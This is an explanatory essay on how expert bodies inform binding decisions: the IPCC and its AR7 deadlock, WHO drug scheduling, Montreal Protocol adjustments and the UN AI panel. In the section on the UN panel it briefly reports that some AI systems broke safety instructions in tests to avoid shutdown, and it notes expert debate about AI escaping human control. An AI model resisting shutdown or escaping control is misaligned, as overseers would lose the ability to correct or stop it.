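Open review gives outsiders a better reason to believe the IPCC, because scientists can read the published comments and check whether the authors ignored a good objection. Authors can still respond badly, as they did to the Japanese comment on the glaciers, but in that case the review left a record that the InterAcademy Council could use to find out what had gone wrong.

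The IPCC also states how sure it is of its findings. Authors first judge how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. They can then rate their confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high" or, where the evidence allows, give a probability. "Likely" means at least a 66 percent chance and "very likely" at least 90 percent. In the first assessment, only the Working Group on physical science used such language. The Working Groups still used different systems in 2007, which is partly why the review recommended a common one.

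Ordinary readers often misunderstand these terms. David Budescu and colleagues tested them in 24 countries and found that people usually placed the probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. Admitting uncertainty does not always reduce trust. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) showed Americans predictions of sea-level rise and found that giving the best and worst cases as well as the most likely figure increased trust in the scientists. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects.

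Stated confidence levels can also help governments that want to delay approval. When delegates met in 2021 to approve the physical science summary, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on warming. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the Working Group, answered that it was a statement of fact. According to De Pryck and Hulme, the Saudi delegation repeatedly used demands for numbers and calibrated terms to delay the meeting and raise doubts.

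The IPCC's mandate to inform policy without recommending it probably matters more to governments than to the public. John Kotcher and colleagues tested on 1,235 Americans whether advocacy damages a climate scientist's credibility. A fictional scientist could call for limits on emissions from coal plants without losing credibility, but lost some by calling for more nuclear power stations. The IPCC might therefore keep most people's trust if it made recommendations, although it could lose some over a single unpopular one.

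Broad authorship explains the IPCC's credibility better than government approval does. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues that agreement among experts is a sign of knowledge when they share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence point the same way, and the experts come from varied social backgrounds. Authors from Brazil, Norway and India are less likely to have inherited the same mistake than colleagues from one laboratory. But the IPCC's authors come disproportionately from a few large countries, so it only partly meets the last condition.

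A good record of prediction is the most convincing reason to trust the IPCC, because outsiders can check it. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007, several of them from IPCC reports, with what later happened. Ten matched the observed temperatures, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. For example, the first IPCC report projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions grew unchecked. This was too high, partly because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than assumed.

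But this record cannot explain why governments listened at first. They agreed on the UN climate treaty in 1992, two years after the first report, when nobody could yet know how its projections would turn out. They had to judge the report by who wrote it, how the writers had worked and whether governments had been involved. Government approval and broad authorship probably helped most in those early years, while accurate predictions have done more to sustain the IPCC's reputation since.

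### Whether consensus makes the summaries too cautious

A text that everyone must accept may leave out the possibilities that worry some experts most. The best-known example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The projection excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the IPCC did not think the science was good enough to quantify it. The report mentioned the omission, but a town planner could easily have mistaken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

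The climate scientist James Hansen blamed "scientific reticence", and Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainties more than they needed consensus. Observations gave the critics some support. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues (2012) found that seas had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with IPCC best estimates of around 2. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) suggested that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists may suffer more for raising a false alarm than for understating a danger, even though understating it may do the public more harm. This is another case of inductive risk, in which scientists' concern for their reputations affects how much evidence they require.

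The errors about Himalayan glaciers and African harvests, however, exaggerated the danger, as did the first report's estimate of warming. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the middle sea-level projection from 1996, about 8 centimetres over 30 years, was close to the 9 centimetres that satellites measured. The match was partly luck, because the projection had underestimated how much ice would melt. Together, these cases don't show a general bias towards caution, but they do show a weakness in dealing with poorly understood extremes.

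The scientists who wrote the 2007 chapter decided to leave out the faster ice flow, so government approval was not the main cause of that weakness. In 2021, governments approved a summary which warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The "likely" range in that case was 0.63 to 1.01 metres. Since "likely" can leave up to a 34 percent chance of a result outside the range, there could be about a 17 percent chance of a rise above 1.01 metres, if high and low results are equally probable. A sea wall built for the top of the range might therefore have about a one-in-six chance of being too low.

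Mike Hulme, a geographer who has written extensively on the IPCC, suggests that it could reveal more disagreement by letting experts vote, publish minority views or give separate estimates. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues collected separate estimates from 22 ice-sheet specialists. Combined, the estimates implied a more than 5 percent chance that sea level would rise by over 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were high. Combining judgements doesn't create new knowledge about ice, and the specialists could share a mistake. But a planner preparing for a rare disaster would be better off with a rough estimate of the danger than with a precise range that excludes it.

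Governments are more clearly responsible for the caution when a sentence bears on what countries should do. The underlying chapters supported both the statement about solar and wind prices that was softened in 2023 and the figures that delegates cut in 2014, so better estimates would not have prevented either change.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments have approved the IPCC's findings for decades, but they still cannot agree on a timeline for its seventh assessment. They settled the timelines for the fifth and sixth with little difficulty, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). The dispute began in January 2024, when most governments backed a faster schedule that would inform the Paris Agreement's 2028 stocktake, but a few "strenuously objected". One person at the meeting told Carbon Brief that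 most of the resistance came from Saudi Arabia, China and India.

Supporters of the faster schedule want the reports to inform the next round of national climate goals. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that governments might otherwise have to act without an agreed scientific view on questions such as how far some warming can be reversed. Opponents say developing countries need more time to review and approve the reports. The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, and the technical part of the global stocktake ends in June 2028.

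In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven possible timetables to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
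| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only the physical science report would be ready by June 2028 under any of the options, but options 1 and 4 would deliver all three reports before the stocktake concludes at that year's UN climate conference. The opponents are right that the schedule is tight, especially for small ministries. Delay would also suit governments that expect the mitigation report to be unwelcome at home, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason matters more.

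When the delegates resumed online in December, they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off choosing a timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). In its press release, the IPCC presented this as allowing its work to continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that meeting online would make it hard for them to take part, according to Carbon Brief.

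Because approval requires consensus, a few governments can hold up the whole programme. But approval alone did not cause this deadlock, since governments also approved the summaries during the earlier, easier cycles.

### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from the IPCC, although American delegates had helped to approve the summaries of all six completed assessments. *Between urgency and inclusion* (Mohite, 2025) reports that the country had pulled out of an IPCC session in February 2025, days before a session in Hangzhou, China, was due to begin. Katherine Calvin, the American co-chair of the Working Group on mitigation, did not attend, and NASA ended its contract for the group's support staff. The withdrawal was part of the same retreat from international organisations that took the country out of the WHO.

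By March 2026 the IPCC's budget was under significant pressure as a result, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the annual budget at only about $9 million, so a few rich countries could replace the American share if they wanted to.

The United States has withdrawn its delegates and money, but about 50 American authors and reviewers are still taking part, according to the same article. After the government stopped nominating authors, a group of American universities with observer status began doing so through the American Geophysical Union. The IPCC has no treaty of its own, and any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may join its sessions, so a later president could probably send delegates back without Senate approval.

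## Two treaties that give expert findings binding effect

Governments may ignore the WHO's emergency advice and the IPCC's reports, but they have less freedom under the treaties on drugs and on the ozone layer. In both fields, states have agreed in advance that an expert finding can lead to a decision that binds them, although the experts do not make that decision alone.

### How the 1971 Convention controls a drug

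The United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) covers drugs such as LSD and MDMA. It sorts them into four lists, called schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. Once a drug is on a schedule, member states must license its manufacture and trade, limit it to medical and scientific use and punish serious violations, if necessary with prison. A new drug goes through these steps:

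1. A state or the WHO notifies the UN Secretary-General that a drug may need international control.
2. The WHO assesses the drug. It asks whether the drug can cause dependence and affect the mind or body in certain ways, or resembles a listed drug in its abuse and ill effects. It also asks whether there is enough evidence of actual or likely abuse to warrant international control.
3. The WHO sends its assessment to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states. The assessment covers how widespread the abuse is, how serious the problem is and how useful the drug is as a medicine. The WHO can also recommend particular controls.
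4. The Commission votes. The WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission also considers economic, social, legal and administrative factors.
5. The decision takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General sends it to the parties.

A decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members, or 36 of 53, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Those 36 governments can bind more than 180 parties, most of which have no seat on the Commission at the time.

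A state that objects to the decision has 180 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review it. The Council also consists of governments, so the appeal is political rather than scientific. It can confirm, change or reverse the decision, which stays in effect during the review.

If the Commission has added a drug to a schedule, a state can also give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls. It can then stay in the treaty but must still apply a minimum, which for a newly controlled Schedule I drug includes licences for makers and sellers, medical prescriptions, and limits on imports and exports.

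This resembles the philosophical division of labour in which citizens choose the aims and experts work out the means, except that here governments take the citizens' place. But the treaty does not fully separate aims from means. Whether abuse is serious enough to "warrant" control depends partly on how much harm one is willing to tolerate, and the treaty leaves that judgement to the WHO. The Commission can also describe almost any objection as social or legal, even if its members doubt the science.

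The United States has given its health officials a stronger role at home. When the Commission considers a change under the 1971 Convention, the health secretary's recommendation binds the American representative, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The secretary is also a politician, but can consult the department's doctors and pharmacologists.

### The dispute over ketamine

States soon disagreed about what "determinative" allows. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that surgeons can use without electricity, and some people also take it for its effects on the mind. China proposed putting it in Schedule I, which bans all use except for science and "very limited medical purposes". The WHO's expert committee advised against any international control. Jelsma (2015) reports in *The ketamine controversy, continued* that the committee thought control would cause a public health disaster by making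 surgery harder in poor rural areas.

The treaty is unclear on whether the WHO can veto a new listing. One could argue that it can, because the procedure requires the WHO to find that a drug meets the criteria, and its medical findings are determinative. But under the voting clause, the Commission only has to take the WHO's communication into account and may consider other factors. The UN's *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015) concluded that the Commission could list ketamine despite the WHO's objection.

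On that reading, the Commission has to accept that ketamine is a valuable anaesthetic but may still decide that the social harm from its abuse matters more. This division of authority is coherent, but it could leave surgeons without the drug. The O'Neill Institute's *Scheduling Ketamine under the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971* warned that this could happen if the WHO had no veto.

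In March 2015 China asked for ketamine to be placed in the mildest schedule instead of the strictest. The Commission put off a decision and asked the WHO for more information, and the WHO again advised against control, according to *WHO recommends not restricting ketamine*, from the American Veterinary Medical Association. The WHO's advice had held off the proposal even though the UN's lawyers thought the Commission was free to reject the advice.

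The Commission has also refused to relax controls when the WHO advised it to. In 2006 the WHO recommended moving dronabinol, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, from Schedule II of the 1971 Convention to the less strict Schedule III (UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 2007). The Commission did not adopt the change, according to the WHO's *Cannabis and cannabis-related substances*. Relaxing a control takes the same 36 votes as imposing one, so a divided Commission leaves existing controls in place.

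### The cannabis votes of 2020

The best-known disagreement between the WHO and the Commission was about cannabis. The Commission held all its votes on the WHO's cannabis proposals under an older treaty, the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), which also covers heroin and cocaine. That treaty allows the Commission to change the schedules "in accordance with the recommendation" of the WHO, but does not call the WHO's assessments determinative. The quoted phrase most naturally means that the Commission can accept or refuse a recommendation but cannot replace it with its own listing.

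The 1961 Convention is easier to use in other ways. The Commission needs only a simple majority, and its decision binds each party on the day the notice arrives. A state that objects has 90 days to request a review by the Council, whose decision is final.

The WHO began its review of cannabis in December 2016 and sent the Commission eight recommendations in January 2019. The most important was to remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV. In the 1961 Convention, unlike the later one, Schedule IV lists especially dangerous drugs with little medical value to offset the danger. Cannabis would stay in Schedule I, whose controls also apply to everything in Schedule IV.

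The Commission postponed the vote in 2019 to give states more time, and again in March 2020 because of the recommendations' complexity. More than 600 experts from over 100 countries attended online meetings that summer. The Commission finally voted on 2 December 2020, almost two years after it had received the advice. UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020), a statement from the UN drugs office, gives the results:

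| WHO recommendation | Convention | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV | 1961 | 27–25–1 | Adopted |
| Add dronabinol to Schedule I | 1961 | 23–28–2 | Rejected |
| Delete dronabinol from Schedule II | 1971 | No vote | Lapsed |
| Add six related forms of THC to Schedule I | 1961 | No vote | Lapsed |
| Delete those six forms from Schedule I | 1971 | No vote | Lapsed |
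| Remove cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 1961 | 24–27–2 | Rejected |
| Exempt cannabidiol products with at most 0.2% THC, by a footnote | 1961 | 6–43–4 | Rejected |
| Put certain dronabinol medicines in Schedule III | 1961 | No separate vote | Rejected |

Three recommendations lapsed because the WHO had made them conditional on moving dronabinol to the 1961 Convention. The Commission therefore never voted on the parts that fell under the 1971 Convention, so states did not override a "determinative" assessment.

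The main result depended on the voting rule. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Decision 63/17* (2020) lists the United States, India and Morocco among the 27 states in favour. With the same scientific case under the 1971 rule, the proposal would have needed 36 votes and failed by nine.

States' reasons for rejecting the other proposals are less clear. The footnote on cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis, lost by the widest margin. But the footnote's 0.2 percent limit raised legal and laboratory questions as well as medical ones, so the 43 governments that voted against it did not necessarily think cannabidiol was dangerous.

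The change that passed was also modest, because Schedule IV requires special measures, including a ban, only if a state considers them necessary, and cannabis is still under all the ordinary controls of Schedule I. The removal from Schedule IV became final on 21 April 2021, according to *History, science, and politics of international cannabis scheduling, 2015–2021*. Relaxing this restriction, which dated from 1961, took more than four years from the start of the WHO's review.

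### How the Montreal Protocol uses its panels

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the early 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, might be destroying it. States agreed to cut production and use of these gases in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). They expected the science to change, so they included a way to tighten the cuts.

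Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they convene expert panels and decide who sits on them and what they study. The panels have a year to report. One covers the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and a third the technology and cost of replacing the harmful substances. Governments do not approve the panels' reports line by line.

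The parties can then use the panels' assessments to make an "adjustment" under Article 2(9). An adjustment can change the cuts for a substance that the Protocol already covers. The UN must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and the proposal needs all of the following:

- two-thirds of the parties present and voting
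- a majority of the developing countries present and voting
- a majority of the other countries present and voting

Suppose 140 developing and 45 developed countries vote on an adjustment. It needs at least 124 votes, including 71 from developing countries and 23 from developed ones. The developing countries could not impose it on their own, even though they have more than two-thirds of the votes. The original 1987 rule required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the biggest users more power. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced that requirement with the double majority, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

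An adjustment binds all parties six months after the UN notifies them, unless the parties have chosen a different date. No state has to ratify it, and the Protocol allows neither reservations nor a partial opt-out like the one for drugs. A state can withdraw only with a year's notice, so even one that gave notice on the day it heard of the adjustment would normally be bound by it for about six months. After leaving, it would face the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties.

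Adding a new substance is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016, for example, the parties agreed in Kigali to control hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to ozone but strongly warm the climate. The amendment could not take effect before January 2019 and needed at least 20 ratifications, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Amendment* (2016).

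### The HCFC adjustment of 2007

Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage the ozone layer, though less. The Protocol originally gave developed countries until 2030 to phase them out, and developing countries until 2040. In September 2007, 191 parties met in Montreal to consider phasing out HCFCs sooner.

According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007), the scientific panel reported that global ozone levels had stopped falling, but that one HCFC was among the main remaining causes of damage. The technology panel recommended a faster phase-out but left open the important question of whether the available alternatives were cost-effective.

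China pointed to a lack of alternatives and to the economic cost. Kuwait thought a faster phase-out was unrealistic because Asian cities were growing so quickly. Brazil and Argentina supported a faster phase-out but wanted it legally tied to funding from richer countries. The parties also argued about the baseline, the level of use from which to measure each developing country's cuts. The United States suggested 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted a later period. If a country's use is growing, a later baseline lets it use more after the same percentage cut.

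The expert panels could estimate the effect of each baseline on the ozone layer, but they could not say what would be fair to a country that was just beginning to buy air conditioners. The delegates settled that by bargaining. Developing countries got the later baseline, 2009–2010, and accepted deeper cuts. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* gives the schedule, which brought both final deadlines forward by ten years apart from small amounts for servicing old equipment:

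| From | Developed countries: share of baseline allowed | Developing countries: share of baseline allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25% | No fixed limit |
| 2013 | 25% | 100% |
| 2015 | 10% | 90% |
| 2020 | 0.5%, for servicing only | 65% |
| 2025 | 0.5%, for servicing only | 32.5% |
| 2030 | 0 | 2.5% a year on average, for servicing only |
| 2040 | 0 | 0 |

The parties also agreed that the Protocol's Multilateral Fund would have enough money to cover all agreed extra costs for developing countries. They adopted the adjustment by consensus on 21 September 2007, and it came into force less than eight months later, on 14 May 2008, according to a Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs notice, *Sdělení Ministerstva zahraničních věcí o přijetí úprav článků 2F a 5 Montrealského*.

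That speed was typical. The first adjustments, agreed in London on 29 June 1990, came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The parties adopted another adjustment in Quito in November 2018, and it came into force on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018).

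Although an adjustment is "binding on all Parties", it can tighten a control only for states that have already ratified that control, which is why it needs no new round of ratification. HCFCs came under control through a 1992 amendment, which 178 of the 191 parties had ratified by the time of the Montreal meeting. The other 13 had never accepted limits on HCFCs, so the adjustment had none to tighten for them.

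The option of a vote may have made consensus easier, because a lone objector in Montreal knew that the others could outvote it. In the IPCC, by contrast, a few governments can hold up a timetable for years. The parties in Montreal still had to bargain, because if most developing countries had thought the money inadequate, they could have blocked the adjustment however strong the science was.

### Who decides, who can object and how fast

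The three procedures differ as follows:

| | 1961 drug convention | 1971 drug convention | Montreal Protocol adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the facts | The WHO | The WHO | Expert panels that the parties convene |
| Who decides | 53 states | 53 states | All parties |
| Votes needed | A simple majority | Two-thirds of all members | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds and a double majority |
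| What an objector can do | Request a review within 90 days | Request a review within 180 days, or apply only minimum controls to a newly added drug | Vote against it, or leave with a year's notice |
| When a decision takes effect | On receipt of the notice | 180 days after the notice | Normally six months after the notice |

The drug conventions give experts a stronger formal role than the ozone treaty does. The WHO can start the process itself, and under the 1961 Convention its recommendation limits what the Commission may do. The ozone panels have no such power, and the parties choose their members and questions. Yet states accepted the ozone panels' main advice in 2007 and adopted only one of the WHO's eight recommendations on cannabis. The WHO's stronger legal position did not make its advice more persuasive. The ozone panels had an advantage because a fund would pay much of the cost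 of following their advice.

It is easier to argue that states consented to an ozone adjustment, because every party can take part in the decision. A party to the drug conventions may be bound by a vote it had no part in, and can only appeal afterwards. However, a smaller body can be quicker to assemble and harder for a single government to obstruct.

All three treaties let a state adopt stricter controls than they require. This reduces the harm if the experts underestimate a danger, since a worried government can act alone. But a government that thinks the experts have exaggerated a danger has to win a vote, find an exception or leave the treaty.

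None of these procedures is fast. An adjustment normally takes at least a year, because six months must pass before the meeting and another six after the notice. Gathering the evidence takes longer still. The closest thing to an emergency power is in the 1961 Convention, which lets the Commission order all parties to apply Schedule I controls to a new drug while it waits for the WHO's finding. States gave this power to the Commission rather than the WHO, so governments can act before the experts have reported when time is short.

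Drugs and ozone-depleting chemicals are also easier to identify and measure than the abilities of an AI system. A chemist can identify ketamine or an HCFC by its molecular structure, a customs officer can send a sample to a laboratory, and governments can report production in tonnes. An AI system's abilities have no comparable formula, and two systems trained with the same amount of computing may have very different abilities. The technical body in a draft agreement on AI would have to keep changing its definition of what is dangerous, which is closer to adding a new substance than to tightening the limit on one already controlled.

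The evidence on drugs and ozone also built up over years, often from harm that had already begun. Doctors saw patients dependent on a drug, and instruments measured the loss of ozone. If the parties in Montreal had set a deadline too late, the next panels could have measured the extra damage and recommended a new deadline. A panel worried about an AI system that might escape human control could not count on being able to correct its mistake.

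## The international scientific panels on AI

Two international groups of experts assess AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Like the IPCC, both review existing research and leave policy to governments, and neither has the power to give orders. Governments must approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the two AI groups don't need that approval.

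### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government commissioned it and chose Yoshua Bengio as its chair. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

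More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Governments can object through their nominees, but Bengio and the writers decide what to print. Outside reviewers have included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

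The International AI Safety Report endorses no particular regulation. It describes what AI systems can do, what risks they create and how well the known safeguards work. This is close to Jeffrey's view that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide, except that the report often has no agreed probability to give. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts thought it implausible that AI would escape human control and others thought it likely, which does not tell a minister whom to believe.

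The 2025 edition also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless rules if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof. The UN panel used the same phrase in 2026. Bengio co-chairs that panel too, and its report cites the International AI Safety Report as a source. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

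### How states designed the UN panel

In September 2024 UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, but they did not settle how far governments should control it. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a May 2025 draft with a "Plenary on AI", similar to the assembly of governments in charge of the IPCC. A committee of 20 would have appointed the panel's experts. The Plenary would have elected ten of the committee's members from states' nominees, and the UN Secretary-General would have chosen the other ten.

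Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel to guide its administration, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that when the resolution passed, the European Union's speaker stressed scientific independence, while the developing countries' speaker stressed sovereignty, equity and help building expertise.

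Both sides had good reasons. A panel with no link to governments might ignore what poorer countries need to know. But the IPCC takes years over each report, and AI systems change within months. Richer countries may also have considered that they could be outvoted, since the 134 developing countries make up 69 percent of the UN's 193 members and would have had a large majority in a plenary with one vote per state.

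States agreed more easily to keep technology companies at a distance. They also agreed more easily to limit the UN's role to administrative support, because UN agencies compete for AI work and money. Oweke writes that members did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, but the office now coordinates it.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* by consensus on 26 August 2025. The final text no longer included the Plenary or detailed rules on how the panel should work. Governments could not agree on those rules, so they left the panel to write its own. States rejected IPCC-style control partly because rich countries opposed it and partly because only a vague text was acceptable to everybody.

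The negotiators also narrowed the panel's subject. A draft of 24 June, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described the resolution as one that "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July the text explicitly limited the panel's activities to the non-military domain, and that limit remained in the final version. This is a serious gap, because a government might refuse to stop developing AI mainly because it fears a rival's army, and the panel is not allowed to assess that fear.

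### The selection of the 40 members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality. The General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026.

The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. 72 countries did not vote. The United States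 had let the founding resolution pass without a vote less than six months earlier.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained from the Assembly's vote on the panel's members. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and a management role at a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 members as a single list, so Ukraine could not vote against one without voting against the rest.

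The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*.

The two bodies differ from the IPCC in these ways:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
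|---|---|---|---|
| What governments do | Set the outline, nominate authors and approve the summary | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who has the final say on the summary | Governments and authors, by consensus | The chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Time for a report | Five to seven years | About a year | Three months for the first one |
| Subject | Climate change | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |

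### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after more than 60 online meetings and three days together in Madrid. The report had to be ready for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva the following week. The next report is due for the Dialogue's second meeting, in New York in May 2027.

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) was that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities. The panel wrote that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It also described more ordinary harms. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics"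 into "intravenous insecticides".

The members said they did not yet know whether AI's help with individual tasks would raise productivity across whole economies, or how much AI increased the danger of someone deliberately causing a pandemic. They had listed the existing rules and codes for AI but found little evidence of how well these worked. The panel therefore could not tell governments which milder measures had already failed, and this matters to anyone designing a halt.

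The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Delegates from 195 governments go through an IPCC summary and would probably have caught such an error.

A week later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised this approach to consensus in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The resolution tells the panel to document scientific disagreements as well as agreement, and the group objected that a single smoothed-over consensus hides who disagreed about what. They wanted the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, set out competing views side by side and state its confidence in each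 finding, much as the IPCC does.

They also noticed that the panel warns against relying on developers to assess their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them. This criticism is fair, but the panel could not easily have avoided the problem because it has no laboratory and no right to inspect unreleased systems. It depends on companies for evidence, much as the WHO depended on China.

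### Conflicts of interest

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A researcher whose salary and shares depend on an AI company has a reason to doubt that its work should stop. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid, because companies employ many of the people who understand the most capable systems and fund much of the research. A panel without any company researchers would know less about systems that nobody outside the companies has studied. Four members cannot outvote the rest, but they may be able to soften a text that aims for broad agreement.

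Under the existing rules, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. As UN "experts on mission", they also promise not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. This promise helps when an employer tells an expert what to write, but an employee with valuable shares in the company may favor it without being told to.

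When Tucker and colleagues wrote, in July, the panel had not published any member's declaration. Other bodies vary a good deal:

- The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database.
- The WHO discloses its advisers' interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

The panel is therefore no more secretive than the IPCC. Tucker and colleagues found that it lacked rules on when a member must step aside and a standing committee to review the declarations. In February, Britain had asked members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. In July the critics could still find no clear account of them.

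The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The report names them but does not give the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues called this a reason for more openness, not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. The field is so small that it is difficult to find anyone without ties, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has also received Omidyar money, according to an editor's note under the article.

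In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties are a reason to look for favouritism, but they don't prove it. Four days before the article appeared, the panel had published a highly critical account of an incident at OpenAI, which one would not expect from a body protecting the company.

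*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) raises a different problem, that each of Bengio's roles may be properly supervised while nobody checks how they fit together. It points out that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, and gave his role as chair of the International AI Safety Report as one reason. He also joined the advisory board of a British programme that funds research on AI safety, and leads a project that the programme supports. Someone who runs safety research has an interest in governments taking the danger seriously, just as a company's employee has an interest in the opposite. If both declared their interests publicly, readers could take them into account.

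### The dispute over the definition of AI

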